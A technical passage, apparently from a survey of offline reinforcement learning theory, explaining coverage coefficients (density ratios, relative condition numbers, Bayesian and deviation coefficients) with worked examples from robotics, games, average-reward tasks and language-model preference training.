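The two are equal if the features are one-hot, meaning each pair has its own feature that is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. A direction that picks out a single pair then gives that pair's ratio, and every other direction gives a weighted average of the pairs' ratios.

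For a case where they differ, let a robot push a part across a table with a force of one newton. The two features are the rightward and forward components of the push. Half the pushes in the log go right, with features (1, 0), and half go forward, with features (0, 1). The expert always pushes diagonally, with features (0.6, 0.8). The log never contains this push, so C_B is infinite. For a direction x = (x₁, x₂), however, the ratio is

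(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² / (½x₁² + ½x₂²)

and its maximum is 2, at x = (0.6, 0.8). If only 1% of the log's pushes go forward, κ rises to about 64. If none do, it is infinite, because the data do not extend in the direction (0, 1) at all.

The example depends on linearity. If a diagonal push wedged the part against a rail, no push in the log would reveal this, but κ would still be 2.

A short derivation shows how κ enters the guarantee. The model's squared error at a pair is roughly proportional to φᵀ(MΣ_B)⁻¹φ, where the matrix Σ_B contains the average products of the features in the data. If the data extend in k independent directions, this quantity averages k/M over the data. It is a sum of terms of the form (x·φ)², so its average over the expert's pairs is at most κk/M. With the remaining factors, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the offline term of MILO's guarantee is at most

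H² · k² · √(D·κ/M)

where D is the number of dimensions of the state. The numbers of states and actions no longer appear, but ten times as many feature directions require 10,000 times as many transitions for the same bound. Chang and colleagues prove a similar bound for Gaussian processes, flexible models that can have infinitely many features. An effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that M noisy samples can distinguish, then takes the place of k.

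The same measure works for offline reinforcement learning. For tasks with linear structure, *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) gives a guarantee that requires κ to be bounded for only one policy. A common alternative is to assume that the data extend at least a little in every direction. In the log with 1% forward pushes, that assumption gives a coefficient of 100 for every policy, while κ is about 1.01 for an expert who always pushes right.

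### Averaging the ratio

Another approach keeps the ratio between occupancies but averages it over the expert's pairs:

C_mean = Σ d^E(s,a) · d^E(s,a)/d^B(s,a)

Suppose that one pair has a probability of 0.001 under the expert and one in a million in the data, while the ratio is close to 1 everywhere else. C_B is then 1,000, but

C_mean ≈ 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1 ≈ 2

In the example with the two bell curves, where C_B is infinite, C_mean is only 1.02. C_mean becomes infinite if the expert's standard deviation is about 41% or more above the operators', or if a pair is missing from the data.

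The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a change of measure that uses the mean ratio. For any error function f,

Σ d^E(s,a) f(s,a) ≤ √( C_mean · Σ d^B(s,a) f(s,a)² )

Because of the square root, this bound is looser than the C_B bound when errors are very small. In the example with the rare pair, let f be 1 where a model is wrong and 0 elsewhere. If the model is wrong on 0.01% of the data, it is wrong on at most 1.4% of the expert's pairs by the C_mean bound and at most 10% by the C_B bound. If it is wrong on one entry in ten million, the bounds are 0.045% and 0.01%. The C_B bound is tighter once the error rate on the data falls below C_mean/C_B², which is two in a million here.

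Many guarantees for value functions already bound the squared error on the data, and Jiang and Xie point out that the mean ratio can directly replace the largest one in these guarantees. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bases its guarantee on such an average for a single policy. According to its review, earlier methods using the average either had to assume coverage of every policy or were computationally intractable.

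### When the expert's own states are the data

The choice between a largest and an averaged ratio also affects how many demonstrations a learner needs. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues study imitators that have only expert data and learn through value functions. Their inverted ratio, with the learner's visits on top and the expert's below, comes in both versions:

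C_∞ = max over π, h and s of d_h^π(s)/d_h^E(s)

C_1 = max over π of Σ_h Σ_s d_h^π(s)²/d_h^E(s)

Here π ranges over the policies the learner might produce. C_1 is the sum of the mean ratios at the H steps, so it lies between H and H·C_∞. If at every step the learner has a 0.1% chance of being in a state with a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio is about 1 elsewhere, C_1 is about 2H, while H·C_∞ is 1,000H.

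Their theorem concerns SPOIL, an existing offline method, and assumes that the expert is optimal and that the learner's class of value functions contains the expert's. Leaving out logarithms and the size of the class, the number of expert samples that suffices for a gap of ε is the smaller of

C_1⁴H⁵R⁸/ε⁸ and C_∞⁴H⁵R⁴/ε⁴

where R is the largest total reward. The formula with C_1 is smaller when C_1·R/ε is below C_∞. With 20 steps, R = 1 and the ratios above, it requires about 39 times fewer samples for a gap of 0.1, but 256 times more for a gap of 0.01. Both formulas give more than 10²⁰ samples for a gap of 0.1, so they are useful only for comparing how the requirements grow. If the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, the requirements fall to C_1²H³R⁴/ε⁴ and C_∞²H³R²/ε².

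The expert has to be optimal because the proof uses the average loss over the expert's states to bound the average over the learner's, which works only if the loss is never negative. If the expert is suboptimal, the learner may do better than the expert in some states and worse in others. These gains and losses can cancel when averaged over the expert's states without cancelling over the learner's.

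Viano and colleagues do not think this kind of coverage is easy to achieve in practice, and their main result replaces it with queries to the expert. For example, suppose two doors lead to two rooms, and in each room one of two levers gives a reward of 1. Both doors are equally good for a player who knows the levers, but the expert always takes the left door. A learner that chooses actions only by their value takes each door half the time. It has no evidence about which lever works in the right-hand room, so its expected loss can be at least 1/4 however many recordings it has. A single query in that room would identify the working lever.

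Behavioural cloning avoids this problem by copying the expert's choice of door, but it needs a policy class that contains the expert's policy. This can be a much stronger requirement than having a value class that contains the expert's values, for example if the expert chooses among equally good actions in a complicated way. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions on which every offline imitator needs on the order of |S|/ε expert trajectories.

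Their interactive method, OVI, does not depend on the number of states. It learns the policy one step of the episode at a time:

1. It runs the policy learned so far up to step h and asks the expert for an action in each state it reaches there.
2. It finds the candidate value function that rates the expert's actions highest relative to its own.
3. It shifts its policy for step h towards actions that this function rates highly, then repeats the search with the same states. The final policy for the step is the average over all the repetitions.

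The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. Interaction therefore helps most when the learner can represent the expert's values but not its policy. When it can represent the policy, the cloning guarantee of Foster and colleagues leaves little room for improvement. Knowing the reward function is not enough, even with interaction, because rewards show which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

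In experiments on four simple control tasks, the expert was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners' networks had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger performed well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the network shrank. A simplified version of OVI performed best at every size and still did well with two units per layer.

### Comparing only the errors a learner can make

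C_B allows for a learner that is wrong at one pair and right everywhere else. The relative condition number is smaller because a linear model usually cannot make such an isolated error. Jiang and Xie generalise this idea to any class 𝓕 of value functions. For a function f, let e_f(s,a) be its inconsistency, meaning f(s,a) minus the reward and the discounted value that f gives to the next state under policy π. Their coefficient for π is

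C_sq = max over f in 𝓕 of E_(d^π)[e_f²] / E_(d^B)[e_f²]

*Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) contains a one-step example in which the data never include the best action. The learner has two candidate value functions, the true one and the wrong one in the table.

| Action | True value | Wrong candidate | Error | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
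| Left | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 50% |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 50% |

The density ratio for the optimal policy, which always goes left, is infinite. But the wrong candidate's mean squared error is 0.17 on the data and 0.01 on the optimal policy's action, so C_sq is about 0.06. The data rule out the wrong candidate, and left is best under the remaining one. This works only because the class is small. If it also contained a function with the correct values for the other two actions but a value of 0.1 for left, the data could not rule it out and C_sq would be infinite.

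Guarantees with C_sq also need Bellman completeness. This condition holds when, for every function in the learner's class, the reward plus the discounted value that the function gives the next state is also in the class. Adding functions to a class can break this condition. Without completeness, a standard method for estimating values can diverge even with unlimited data and a class that contains the true values.

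Jiang and Xie also give a coefficient, C_avg, that squares the average error under π instead of averaging the squares:

C_avg = max over f in 𝓕 of (E_(d^π)[e_f])² / E_(d^B)[e_f²]

If the errors are linear in the features, the data need to cover only the policy's mean feature vector. Suppose the log contains only pushes to the right, while the expert pushes right and forward (0.6, 0.8) half the time and right and backward (0.6, −0.8) the other half. Here κ is infinite, but C_avg is at most 0.36 because errors in the forward component cancel out on average. This coefficient guarantees an accurate estimate only of the policy's return, and the estimated values of individual pairs can still be wrong.

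If f can have any pattern of errors, C_avg becomes the mean ratio. Jiang and Xie say that C_sq does too, but it becomes C_B, the largest ratio, because f may have an error at only the worst-covered state-action pair.

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) defines a similar coefficient for learners that estimate transitions. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of a model's squared error on the policy's pairs to its squared error on the data. The error at a pair is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true dynamics give to any event. For example, a log may contain only gentle pushes, while the expert pushes hard. If the only wrong candidate misjudges the chance of a slip by 0.1 for gentle pushes and 0.2 for hard ones, the coefficient is 0.04/0.01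 = 4, although C_B is infinite.

### Averaging over plausible models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, call a coefficient of this kind robust concentrability, because it takes the worst model that is consistent with the data. They also define a Bayesian version, which weights each model m by its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data:

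C_Bayes = E_m[error² of m on the policy's pairs] / E_m[error² of m on the data]

They prove that this ratio of two averages is never larger than the robust coefficient over the same models, provided the average error on the data is not zero. The ratio is a weighted average of the models' individual ratios, with weights proportional to each model's probability times its error on the data, so it cannot exceed the largest individual ratio.

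Ni and colleagues use two wrong models to show that the Bayesian coefficient can be strictly smaller than the robust one. The first model is slightly wrong everywhere, and the second is right on all the data but wrong about a state-action pair that the policy visits and the data don't contain. The second model makes the robust coefficient infinite, but the Bayesian coefficient stays finite as long as the first model keeps some probability.

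In the example with the pushes, suppose the slightly wrong model has a probability of 90%. The true model has 5%, and so does a third model that is right about gentle pushes but misjudges hard ones by 0.5. C_Bayes is then about 5.4. More gentle pushes would rule out the slightly wrong model without separating the other two. When the slightly wrong model's probability has fallen to 1%, C_Bayes is about 1,240. The guarantee is proportional to √(C_Bayes/M), so this growth cancels the benefit of more data. A finite C_Bayes at one dataset size therefore does not imply that the learner will eventually find a good policy.

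Ni and colleagues also cite a result that robust concentrability is at most the largest density ratio. This bound holds if the policy's pairs come from the true task, but their definition takes them from the candidate model. Suppose the data come from the expert, so C_B is 1, and an episode has two steps. The expert's first action always leads to room A, but a candidate model predicts room B with probability 0.1. The model is right about A and completely wrong about B. Its mean squared error is 0.005 on the data but 0.055 on the path it predicts, so the coefficient is at least 11.

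The NEUBAY learning method trains a policy to do well on average over plausible models and to adapt during use. In a two-armed bandit test, the data covered only one arm, which gave a reward half the time. A learner with a heavy enough penalty for uncertainty always played that arm. The Bayesian learner briefly tried the other arm and kept playing it if it gave more reward, losing only a little reward when it gave less. On 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that had moderate coverage.

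## Problems in which covering the expert is not enough

Even when the data cover a good policy well, a learner can lack a guarantee if its value estimates come from a restricted class of functions, if an opponent can change the course of the task, if the task never ends, or if the data consist of long written responses.

### Restricted classes of value functions

If a task has few enough states for a table of values, a pessimistic learner needs only a finite C*. A robot that sees camera images must instead choose its value estimates from a restricted class, such as the functions that a neural network can represent. The mildest common assumption about this class is realizability, meaning here that the class contains the optimal policy's value function. In supervised learning, a realizable class and sufficient data are enough to learn accurate predictions. Jiang and Xie point out that this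 often fails in reinforcement learning, where the learner never observes the long-run values it must predict.

The standard method, fitted Q-iteration, is value iteration with a restricted function class. In each round, it fits a function from the class to targets computed from its previous estimates. Bellman completeness ensures that some function in the class matches these targets, and without it the estimates can diverge.

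For example, suppose a task has two states and one action, which always leads to the second state. All rewards are 0, and the two states are equally common in the data. The learner estimates the first state's value as θ and the second's as 2θ, where θ is its only parameter. The class is realizable, because θ = 0 gives the true values. But both targets in the next round are 2γθ, and only the zero function in the class gives both states the same value. The least-squares fit changes θ to 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.99, a θ that starts at 1 grows to about 5,500 after 50 rounds. The coefficient is only 1.98 for episodes that start in the first state.

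A better algorithm could avoid this failure, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can avoid all such failures, even if the data cover every policy. In their construction, only the first decision matters. A safe action leads to a steady reward of about 3/8 per step. A risky action leads to a random room from a hidden group, and the room then leads to a state X with a reward of 1 per step or a state Y with none. Rooms outside the hidden group lead to Y or to a third state, Z. No policy can reach these rooms, but the data contain them as often as the rooms in the group.

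| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a room in the group leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that any other room leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of logged room visits that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged room visits that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better first action | Safe | Risky |

The overall frequencies are identical, so the learner can tell the tasks apart only by seeing the same room more than once. With a million rooms and 100 recorded transitions, the chance of any repeat is below 1%. The reward in Z also differs between the tasks, but it never appears in the log. Foster and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) transitions, where S is the number of states. This holds even though the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and the learner has only two candidate value functions,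 one of which is correct for every policy.

The difficulty comes from irrelevant data, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the log contained only rooms that some policy can reach, the learner could count how often those rooms lead to X. A second theorem covers logs produced by real policies. The number of transitions must then grow with the number of states, or exponentially with either the all-policy coefficient C or the horizon. The term in C is 2^(C/32), which is about a million at C = 640 but only 4 at C = 64, so the theorem gives a large lower bound only when coverage is fairly poor.

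The lower bound does not apply to a learner that can interact with the environment starting from the recorded states. In that case, coverage of every policy is enough if the function class contains every policy's value function.

### Adding a class of density ratios

A learner that has only the log can succeed with a different kind of help. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, give it a second class of functions, which contains candidates for the ratio w(s,a) between a good policy's occupancy and the data. Their method, PRO-RL, solves

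max over w, min over v of { (1−γ)·E[v(s₀)] + E_data[ w(s,a)·(r + γv(s′) − v(s)) − λ·w(s,a)²/2 ] }

where s₀ is a starting state and v is a candidate value function. The inner minimum penalises a w that no policy could produce, for example one with more visits leaving a state than entering it. The last term, whose strength λ the user sets, keeps the solution close to the data. The learned policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to w times the behaviour policy's probability.

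The last term is essential. Suppose that, in the earlier task with two doors and a pair of levers in each room, people in the log open both doors but nobody pulls a lever in the right-hand room. Both rooms have an optimal value of 1, so without the last term the objective is the same whether w favours the left door or the right. The learner may then go right and have to guess which lever to pull. With the last term, the solution gives the right-hand room a strictly lower value, because the data contain no way to continue from there.

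If the optimal policies with and without the last term both have a coefficient of C, PRO-RL needs an amount of data that grows as C⁶/((1−γ)⁶ε⁶), times the logarithm of the sizes of the two classes. ε is the permitted loss on a scale where returns lie between 0 and 1. Halving ε or doubling C requires 64 times as much data. Zhan and colleagues also analyse a version that limits w to a chosen maximum. This version is compared with the best policy within that limit, so it needs coverage of only one policy.

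This is consistent with the lower bound. In Task B, the optimal policy visits exactly the rooms in the hidden group, so each possible group has its own ratio. With a million rooms, a class containing all these ratios has more than 2^800,000 members, and the logarithm of its size is again on the order of the number of states. Ratio realizability therefore helps only with substantial prior knowledge of which states matter.

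Safety limits make the problem harder. In *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) study a learner that must maximise one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. This also leads to a max-min problem, whose solutions are saddle points, where neither side can improve its result by changing only its own choice. They construct a task with a saddle point whose policy is not optimal, even though the learner's classes contain the optimal policy, its occupancy and the optimal value function for every weighting of the rewards.

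They address this by assuming that the value class covers every candidate policy, while the data still have to cover only an optimal one. If some policy also meets the thresholds by a margin, the required data grow as C*²/ε², so doubling the coefficient quadruples the data needed. Unlike PRO-RL in its basic form, their method does not require the behaviour policy to be known. On eight simulated tasks, it was the only one of eight methods to stay within the safety limit every time, using 30% of the permitted cost on average. But it was also very cautious, with an average reward score of 0.30, whereas cloning only safe episodes averaged 0.52 and 82% of the permitted cost.

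### Opponents who leave the recorded path

In a game, the states that a player visits also depend on the opponent. Suppose that both players in the recordings follow a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the usual measure of success is the Nash gap. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the learned policy. With V for the first player's return, μ for the first player's policy and ν for the second's,

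Nash gap = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′)

In one example game, the opponent can either pass, which ends the game in a draw, or challenge. After a challenge, the learner chooses one of four replies. The right reply leads to a draw, and the learner loses 1 point with any of the others. An expert knows the right reply, so the opponent gains nothing by challenging and always passes in the recordings.

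A learner can copy this play perfectly and do as well as the expert against the recorded opponent. But the recordings contain no replies to a challenge. If the learner picks a reply at random, it loses 0.75 points on average when the opponent challenges.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, measure this problem with a deviation coefficient. It compares how often the players reach a state when one of them switches to a best response against the expert with how often the recordings contain that state:

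C_dev = max over s and ν of d^(μ_E,ν)(s) / d^(μ_E,ν_E)(s)

where μ_E and ν_E are the two experts' policies and ν ranges over the best responses to μ_E. The full definition also includes the same ratio with the players' roles exchanged. In the example, challenging is a best response because it also ends in a draw, so C_dev is infinite.

Freihaut and colleagues prove that a learner without further interaction cannot avoid dependence on this coefficient. For every learning algorithm there is a game with an infinite C_dev in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1−γ), even with unlimited recordings and known transitions. Known transitions help a single imitator steer back to the expert's states, but an opponent can steer it away again. In the example, a learner can know that a challenge leads to four possible replies and still not know which one is right.

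A small change to the game shows that a finite C_dev is not enough either. If the right reply instead wins the learner 1 point, challenging an expert is a mistake, so passing is the only best response and C_dev is 1. But the recordings don't change, and a learner that replies at random still loses half a point on average to an opponent who challenges. The coefficient in Freihaut and colleagues' guarantee for behavioural cloning stays infinite in this game, because a challenge remains a best response to the clone, although they had suggested that the coefficient approaches C_dev with unlimited data.

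The same group proved this in a follow-up, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), with a similar three-state game. The number of recordings needed depends on C_max, which is defined over best responses to every policy the learner might end up with, not only to the expert. Any learner without interaction needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² recordings to reach a Nash gap of ε. Cloning needs at most about H⁴·S·A·C_max²/ε², where A is the number of actions of the player who has more.

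Recordings of weak opponents are therefore useful. In the changed game, an equilibrium opponent never challenges, so the right reply appears in the data only if a weak player challenges an expert. If this happens in a tenth of the recorded games, the ratio for the state after a challenge is at most 10.

Otherwise the learner can query the experts. MURMAIL, from the first paper, searches for opponents that lead to states where the learner and the expert disagree most, and queries the expert there. It needs no coverage, but its number of queries grows as 1/ε⁸. MAIL-WARM, from the follow-up, first learns how to reach every state, and needs about H⁷·S³·A³/ε² queries. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is fewer than the cloning guarantee requires only if C_max exceeds H^1.5·S·A. With 10 steps, 100 states and four actions, that threshold is about 12,600, so recordings with moderately good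 coverage can still be the better choice.

### Tasks that never end

For a machine that runs without a break, the natural objective is the long-run average reward. A policy's long-run distribution gives the share of time it eventually spends in each state. Covering this distribution does not require covering transient states, which the policy passes through on the way to its long-run states.

*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) proves that covering the best policy's long-run distribution is not enough in general. Its example has two states, which can stand for a machine that is running (reward 1 per step) or jammed (reward 0). The machine has two settings. While it is running, one setting never causes a jam and the other causes one every million steps on average. While it is jammed, one setting clears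 the jam with probability 1/20 per step and the other never does. Under the best policy, the machine eventually runs all the time, so the policy's long-run distribution does not include the jammed state.

Suppose the log contains a million samples of each setting while the machine runs and 20 of each while it is jammed. The log has a 37% chance of showing no jam starting and a 36% chance of showing no jam clearing. With a probability of about 13%, it shows neither, so neither setting appears to have any effect in either state. A learner that guesses may then choose the setting that causes jams while the machine runs and the one that never clears them while it is jammed, which gives a long-run average of 0.

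If the learner's only mistake were choosing the wrong setting for the running machine, it would do little harm, because a learner that can clear jams has a jammed machine only about 0.002% of the time. More data on the running machine would eventually reveal the jams, but for any fixed amount of data, Zurek and colleagues can construct a task in which jams are too rare to appear.

This difficulty is easy to miss in discounted and finite-horizon guarantees. In a 100-step episode that starts with the machine running, the chance of a jam is at most 0.01%, so the learner hardly needs to know how to clear one. With no time limit, however, the wrong setting is certain to cause a jam eventually. Letting γ approach 1 in the usual discounted coefficient does not help, because the weight of the transient states then shrinks to zero.

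A limited amount of data on recovery solves this problem. Let T be the expected time that the best policy needs to reach a suitably chosen central state from the worst starting point. In the example, T is 20 steps. Zurek and colleagues show that, up to constants and logarithms, it is enough to have T² samples of the best policy's action in every state, in addition to coverage of its long-run distribution. They also prove that about T samples per state can be too few. Apart from logarithms, the number needed per state does not grow as the learner aims for higher accuracy. A log from an operator who occasionally has to clear a jam may therefore be more useful for learning than one from an operator who keeps the machine running perfectly.

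### Whole responses in language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is everything written so far, so responses that differ at one token never reach the same state afterward. The occupancy ratio at the last token is therefore the ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the ratios for each token. If a target model gives every token in a 100-token response 1.1 times the probability that the model that generated the data does, the ratio for the response is about 13,800.

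Jiang and Xie use a task with one state and two actions to show how much a learner normally gains from using states. If the data come from random choices and the target policy always picks the same action, the ratio over state-action pairs is 2 at any sequence length, while the ratio over whole sequences doubles with every action. A learner that uses the single state avoids this growth, but a language model never revisits a state, so it cannot do the same.

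In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use ratios over responses to compare two ways of training a model on human preferences. Both start from a reference model and pairs of responses that people have ranked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the rankings and then trains the language model on responses that it generates itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the ranked pairs alone. Both aim for a high reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

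J(π) = E[reward] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL penalty is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces. RLHF can measure this penalty because it samples responses from π during training, whereas DPO cannot because it uses only recorded responses.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, of which the reference model produces only the first two. A DPO policy implies a reward for each response. Suppose this reward is 0.01 too low for both recorded responses. With β = 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), and the missing 9.5% goes to the third response. The policy fits the recorded data almost perfectly, but its KL penalty is infinite because the reference model never produces the third response.

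DPO therefore needs global coverage, a bound on the ratio for every policy and every response. If the policies are unrestricted, this is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 responses of ten tokens, and the bound must be at least that large. RLHF needs the bound only for policies close enough to the reference model, because a bounded reward model limits the penalty term KL(π ‖ π_ref) to 2R/β, where R is the maximum reward.

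The bound for these policies can still be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a policy within it can respond every time with an answer that the reference model produces once in 485 million attempts. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the optimal policy is not enough for RLHF for this reason. Explicit pessimism would solve the problem in theory, but the known method is computationally intractable.

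HyPO, a compromise between DPO and standard RLHF, adds to DPO a penalty computed on the model's own responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5%, and reduced the distance to the reference model from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still lower than that of standard RLHF.

The largest ratio can also be too pessimistic about what a model has learned. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pre-training on a large body of text prepares a model for later training. They consider best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a task-specific reward picks the best. Instead of the largest ratio, they use the probability that the ratio exceeds N:

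Cov_N = P( π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N ), with the response y drawn from π

Here x is the prompt, π̂ is the trained model and π is the distribution it should cover. A small Cov_N is provably necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do nearly as well as π. This makes sense because a response that π̂ produces much less than 1/N as often as π does will probably not appear among N attempts.

A response that makes up 0.1% of the training distribution has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 training examples. If it doesn't appear, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it probability zero. The largest ratio and the KL divergence are then both infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.001.

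The KL divergence, which ordinary pre-training reduces, can predict later success poorly. It tends to grow with response length, and a bound based on it requires N to be about exp(KL/ε) attempts for a loss of ε, or 485 million attempts for a KL of 2 and a loss of 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage without this dependence on length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, longer sequences increased the final KL but not the coverage measure Cov_N. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL was still improving, and for large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than the KL did.
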